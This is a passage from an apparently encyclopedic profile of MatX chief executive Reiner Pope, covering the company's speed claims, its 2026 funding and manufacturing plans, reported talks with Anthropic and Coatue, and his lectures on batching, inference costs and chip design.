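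This is good evidence that labs will write software for chips other than Nvidia's, but weaker evidence that they will do it for a start-up's first chip, since most of the alternatives Pope lists come from companies as large as Google, AMD and Broadcom. OpenAI has since built its own chip, Jalapeño. Lorica (2026) interviewed Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, about it in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*. The chip supports Pope's point about CUDA, but a lab with its own chip has less need of his. Pope's answer on Cheeky Pint, before Jalapeño's first results, was that five labs buying from one supplier can pay for five times as much research. He added that a lab can't really fit a chip to its own model, because the model will have changed by the time the chip is ready.

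### Targets, not measurements

MatX has made several claims about speed:

| When | Claim | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | At least ten times better than Nvidia's GPUs at training and running language models | Data Center Dynamics |
| 2024 | Under 10 milliseconds per token for models with 70 billion weights | SiliconANGLE |
| 2026 | Higher throughput than any announced system, with latency as low as that of SRAM-first chips | MatX |
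| Undated | More than 2,000 tokens a second on large mixture-of-experts models | Sacra |

MatX had no finished chip on which to measure any of this when it announced the MatX One. Sacra's *Etched Production Lead Over MatX* makes the same point when comparing MatX with Etched, a rival start-up that had already received chips from the factory.

The claims also describe rather different products. If the 2,000 tokens a second are for a single user, which is the most likely reading, each token takes half a millisecond, a twentieth of the 10-millisecond limit MatX promised in 2024. The company said then that it put performance per dollar first and latency second, and Pope says HBM-based chips can reach 10 milliseconds. Yet he told Sekar and Lyons that combining the two kinds of memory was a core idea from the start. Either MatX was being cautious in 2024, or low latency became a bigger part of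 the plan later.

Pope can reliably predict the chip's peak speed, but it is much harder to know in advance how much of that peak a real model can use. He says buyers should be suspicious of peak figures for that reason. The tenfold claim has another weakness, because Nvidia keeps releasing faster GPUs and MatX, which promises "10× more computing power" on its home page, doesn't say which chip it is comparing with.

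## Chief executive in 2026: funding, manufacturing and public lectures

On 24 February 2026, MatX announced the MatX One and a $500 million Series B, about four times everything it had raised before. Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm, led the round with Situational Awareness, the investment fund of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026) puts the round at slightly more than $500 million. MatX wouldn't give an exact valuation, only "several billion dollars".

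MatX said the money would pay for finishing the chip and quickly scaling up manufacturing. On Cheeky Pint, Pope mentioned only manufacturing. The investors included two supply-chain companies, the chipmaker Marvell and the chip-design firm Alchip.

Two of Pope's main interviewers also invested in MatX. Dwarkesh Patel is an angel investor, which he disclosed in both of his lectures with Pope. John Collison invested along with his brother Patrick. In the Cheeky Pint transcript, Collison asks about the round but doesn't mention his own stake. Jane Street sponsored both of Patel's episodes. These ties don't matter much for the lectures, which are mostly arithmetic that anyone can check, but they matter more for Pope's remarks about demand and schedules, for which listeners have only his word.

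### From tape-out to a working chip

Pope estimates that developing a chip and making it in small volumes costs about $100 million, presumably including the tape-out, which he puts at $30 million. Most of the $30 million goes on masks, the stencils the factory uses to print the transistors and the 15 or so layers of metal wiring above them. Once the masks exist, each additional chip costs about $1,000.

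A company can avoid this expense by buying FPGAs, chips that their owners can rewire at any time. Pope told Patel in the May lecture that the first FPGA costs only $10,000, but that the flexibility wastes a lot of silicon. An FPGA imitates ordinary gates with small lookup tables, each built from about 32 gates. To check whether four inputs are all 1, a custom chip needs three AND gates, while an FPGA uses a whole table. If every FPGA costs $10,000 and every custom chip after the first costs $1,000, the tape-out pays for itself after about 3,300 chips. FPGAs still suit companies that change their circuits every month.

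Pope says the first tape-out is good enough to sell about half the time. The company makes perhaps a thousand chips, tests them and goes into production. Otherwise it has to fix either the physical layout or a mistake in the logic. It can often do this by changing only the metal layers, which costs about $100,000, but a serious mistake means paying the $30 million again. More testing beforehand would catch more mistakes, but the engineers have to stop testing at some point.

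MatX can afford one or two failed tape-outs. Even if each attempt had only a 50% chance of success and every failure required a complete new tape-out, MatX would need two attempts on average, which would cost $60 million, or 12% of the February round. The delay would hurt more, because the first chips take four or five months to come back after tape-out.

In February, Pope predicted a tape-out "in under a year" and chips around the end of 2026. To have chips by then, MatX would have needed to tape out by about August. A tape-out in February 2027 would nearly meet the first forecast, but the chips wouldn't arrive until June or July. Sacra says in an undated note that MatX hadn't yet taped out, and no report of a tape-out had surfaced by early December 2026. MatX may have taped out without announcing it, but the end-of-year date looks unlikely on the public evidence.

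When Collison looked forward to chatting with a model on MatX chips in 2027, Pope cautioned that it might at first be "in the 1% experiment of the users". He would like to release a chip every year after that, alternating between new manufacturing technology and a new architecture.

### Making chips by the gigawatt

In April 2026 Pope told Sekar and Lyons, in *Designing AI Chips From First Principles for LLMs*, that the biggest doubt he hears is whether a start-up can manufacture in huge volumes. AI companies now measure their orders in gigawatts of power drawn by the finished data centres, and Pope says Nvidia's chips sell for about $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. He would like MatX to ship several gigawatts' worth of chips a year.

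At $30,000 per chip, the price he uses in his examples, one gigawatt is 500,000 to 670,000 chips. If MatX could make them for a quarter of Nvidia's selling price, which is a guess, it would need about $4 billion to $5 billion per gigawatt, much of it before customers paid. The February round would cover roughly an eighth of that.

MatX also has to obtain the parts. It plans to have TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, make the processors, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the world's HBM. Even the racks are difficult, because they have to bring in a lot of power, remove heat, and hold thick bundles of cable that lose data if bent too sharply. They also need spare chips, because in a cluster of 100,000 some are always broken. Pope says that about 10% extra is enough if someone replaces broken chips within a day or so. For a data centre in space, where nobody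 could replace them, he would send up twice as many chips as needed, so the saving on power would have to pay for the extra chips.

Suppliers are wary of reserving capacity for a company that may not exist in a year. Pope's solution is to find buyers first, since their interest reassures the suppliers. Collison suggested that this meant showing up with "fairly ironclad contracts". Pope seemed to agree, replying, "That's the nature of it", but he didn't say that anyone had signed. He told Sekar and Lyons that the frontier labs had shown the most interest. No report naming a customer has surfaced.

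The February round also helps MatX with suppliers, because it pays for equipment they set up specially for MatX and shows them that the company can stay in business. MatX deals with TSMC through a company that already has a relationship with the factory and does much of the final design work. Pope didn't name this company, but it may be Alchip or Marvell, which are both investors in MatX and offer such services.

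### Talks with Anthropic and Coatue

In August 2026, two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had discussed buying MatX for roughly $7 billion (Cherney and Hu, 2026, *Anthropic planned, then abandoned $7 billion purchase of MatX, sources say*). A third said the discussions had turned to a partnership. The reporters couldn't find out why the two sides had dropped the purchase. Anthropic declined to comment, and MatX didn't respond.

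Anthropic wanted to speed up work on its own chip. It had met several chip start-ups in the preceding weeks and had hired Clive Chan, who worked on OpenAI's chip, and Amir Salek, who had worked on Google's. Cherney and Hu took the talks with MatX as a sign that Anthropic might want a chip for training models. Pope designed the MatX One for both training and inference, but he expected to sell it for inference first because buying an inference cluster is less risky for a lab.

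Pope argues for independent chip companies on the grounds that several labs can share the cost of one supplier's research. A sale would have fit poorly with that argument, because the other labs would have had to buy their chips from a competitor. A partnership might avoid this, depending on its terms, but no terms have become public.

In early September, The Information published *Coatue, MatX in Talks on New Multibillion Chip-Financing Venture*, about a possible joint venture between MatX and the investment firm Coatue Management. According to a Chinese translation of the article, Z Potentials' *Coatue考虑与AI芯片创企MatX成立合资企业，并提供数十亿美元资金* (2026), the venture would help MatX get round shortages of money and hardware. Coatue would put in billions of dollars to buy memory and logic chips and to finance manufacturing capacity at companies such as TSMC, much as large customers like Broadcom do. The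 talks were at an early stage.

Coatue was also discussing an investment in MatX itself, and here the reports disagree:

| | Valuation in the new round | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cherney and Hu, August | About $4 billion | One unnamed person |
| The Information, September, in Z Potentials' translation | At least twice February's roughly $4 billion | Several unnamed people |

The price may have risen in the days between the reports, different investors may have been discussing different terms, or Reuters's source may have given the February valuation. It would be surprising for MatX to seek money at a $4 billion valuation just after Anthropic had considered paying $7 billion for it. But all the figures come from anonymous sources, and the higher one was published in English only behind a paywall.

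No report that either deal had closed had surfaced by early December 2026.

### The blackboard lectures

Pope gave two blackboard lectures on Patel's podcast in the spring of 2026. The first, *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, in April, was about running language models in a data centre. Patel began it by asking why some coding services charge six times as much for answers that arrive 2.5 times as fast. The second, in May, built up from logic gates to whole chips.

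The main reason, Pope said, is batch size. He looked for the batch at which the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, the same comparison as in the PaLM work. In a mixture of experts, the chips read all the weights but multiply each token by only the active ones, so the two times are equal when

batch size = (multiplications per second ÷ weights read per second) × (total weights ÷ active weights)

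The first ratio is about 300 on most GPUs when the weights take four bits each. It has stayed fairly steady because Nvidia has increased both speeds from one generation to the next. Pope took the second ratio to be 8, based on a DeepSeek model. Multiplying the two ratios gives a batch of 2,400 requests, which he rounded to 2,000. He said companies might go two or three times higher in practice.

The 8 looks too low. Pope got it from his figure of 32 out of 256 experts in use, but the correct ratio is total weights to active weights. By his own figures for DeepSeek V3, that is about 700 billion to 37 billion, or 19, which gives a batch of about 5,700. The method is still sound, and the result is within the margin he allowed.

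Running one request at a time can cost a thousand times as much per token as running a large batch, which is why a fast service costs more. Paying more can't increase speed indefinitely on a given set of chips, because they have to read the weights for each token. A very slow service wouldn't be much cheaper than a normal one, because larger batches don't reduce the multiplications or KV cache each request needs.

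Pope compared the system to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request that just misses one train waits 20 milliseconds for the next and then spends 20 on board, so the longest delay is 40. At about 64 trains a second, a batch of 2,000 requests produces 128,000 tokens per second. Pope recalled that Google's Gemini models handled hundreds of millions of tokens per second worldwide, about a thousand times as much. Patel had thought a new company could easily reach 2,000 users, but a thousandth of Gemini's traffic seemed to him like a lot. Pope had left out the time needed to read the KV cache. Including it would raise the best batch size.

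Later in the lecture, Pope estimated how much text a lab should train a model on. He started from the rule of thumb that when one cost falls as another rises, their total is often lowest where the two are about equal. For example, x + 1/x is smallest when x is 1 and both terms are 1. A lab can spend more on training a small model for longer and then less on running it, so Pope guessed that it should spend about as much on training as on inference.

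Training takes six operations per weight for each token, and inference takes two. But inference uses the chips perhaps 30% as efficiently, so a token costs about the same either way. A model should therefore learn from roughly as many tokens as it will later process for users, which is a very large number for a popular model. Patel's heading for this part of the lecture suggests that labs may train models on 100 times as much text as they would to minimize training cost alone. Pope stressed that he was guessing, since the labs don't publish the figures he would need.

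### Larger models, with contexts about as long as now

Pope's forecasts are mostly about what will make models faster and cheaper. He doesn't discuss AI safety or governance in either the Cheeky Pint interview or the one with Sekar and Lyons.

He told Collison that models' weight counts should grow much faster than their context lengths, which he expected to stay about the same or increase a few times. He gave the reasons in his April lecture. In a larger batch, more requests share each read of the weights, but each request's KV cache must still be read separately. Pipelining also makes room for more weights without making room for more cache.

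Mixtures of experts let a lab add weights without adding much arithmetic. Pope showed Patel results from an older paper in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active weights matched an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. The larger total number of weights saved only about 70% of the arithmetic. Pope still called this a "pure win" for speed in a service with enough users, though the extra weights take up memory.

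Collison objected that models seemed to have stopped growing in the past year or two, while labs focused on better training. Pope replied that labs could also improve models by having them write more "thinking tokens", the text in which a model works through a problem. But thinking tokens take up room in the context, so using more of them brings models somewhat closer to the limit he was describing.

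For long tasks, he expected models to keep summarising their earlier text whenever they reach a limit, such as 300,000 tokens. He thought this crude method had beaten cleverer ones partly because it is easy to improve. An engineer can rewrite and test the summary instructions in minutes, while a new model design takes months to train.

The forecast favors MatX, whose chip has a lot of arithmetic capacity and keeps the weights in SRAM. If contexts grew faster than models, memory bandwidth would matter more and the chip would have less of an advantage. Pope's reasoning is good, but his company already depended on the conclusion being right.

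He told Sekar and Lyons that about 95% of the news about models makes no difference to chip design. AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search, are a partial exception. A chatbot might keep a user's KV cache for 30 seconds or a minute while the user thinks of a reply. An agent may need its cache again seconds later, after checking an email, or hours later, after a long computing job finishes. So Pope sees growing demand for separate storage for idle caches.

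### How much AI can speed up chip design

MatX uses AI in its own work, and Pope thinks it could shorten the parts of chip design that resemble programming. After the architects settle the overall plan, engineers write the circuits in a language such as Verilog and test them, which he estimates takes nine to 15 months. AI works best when a computer can score the result, and at this stage a computer can check whether the code compiles, how much area and power the circuit uses, and how many tests it passes. MatX is trying to arrange more of its work so that a computer can score it.

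Pope said in February that models were already very good at Rust and Python but had much less training in Verilog, and almost none in writing a plan for a whole chip. The quality of such a plan is hard to score. He wanted a model trained specially for MatX, but the labs he had spoken to preferred to put any improvements into their main models, where MatX's competitors could use them too.

The next stage, physical design, turns the code into gates and then into the shapes that the factory prints. Pope saw no clear way to shorten it. Engineers do much of the work in graphical programs, where they place parts on the chip, so a model that is good at writing code helps less. Researchers had built specialised AI for this job even before large language models, but most of that work aimed to improve layouts rather than produce them faster. Pope thought Synopsys and Cadence, which sell the design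 software, should work on speed.

Pope's goal is to get from a plan to a tape-out in one month. The factory would then need four or five months to deliver the first chips. He doubts that anyone would want a new chip every month, because a data centre takes about a year to fill and would end up with a mix of different chips.
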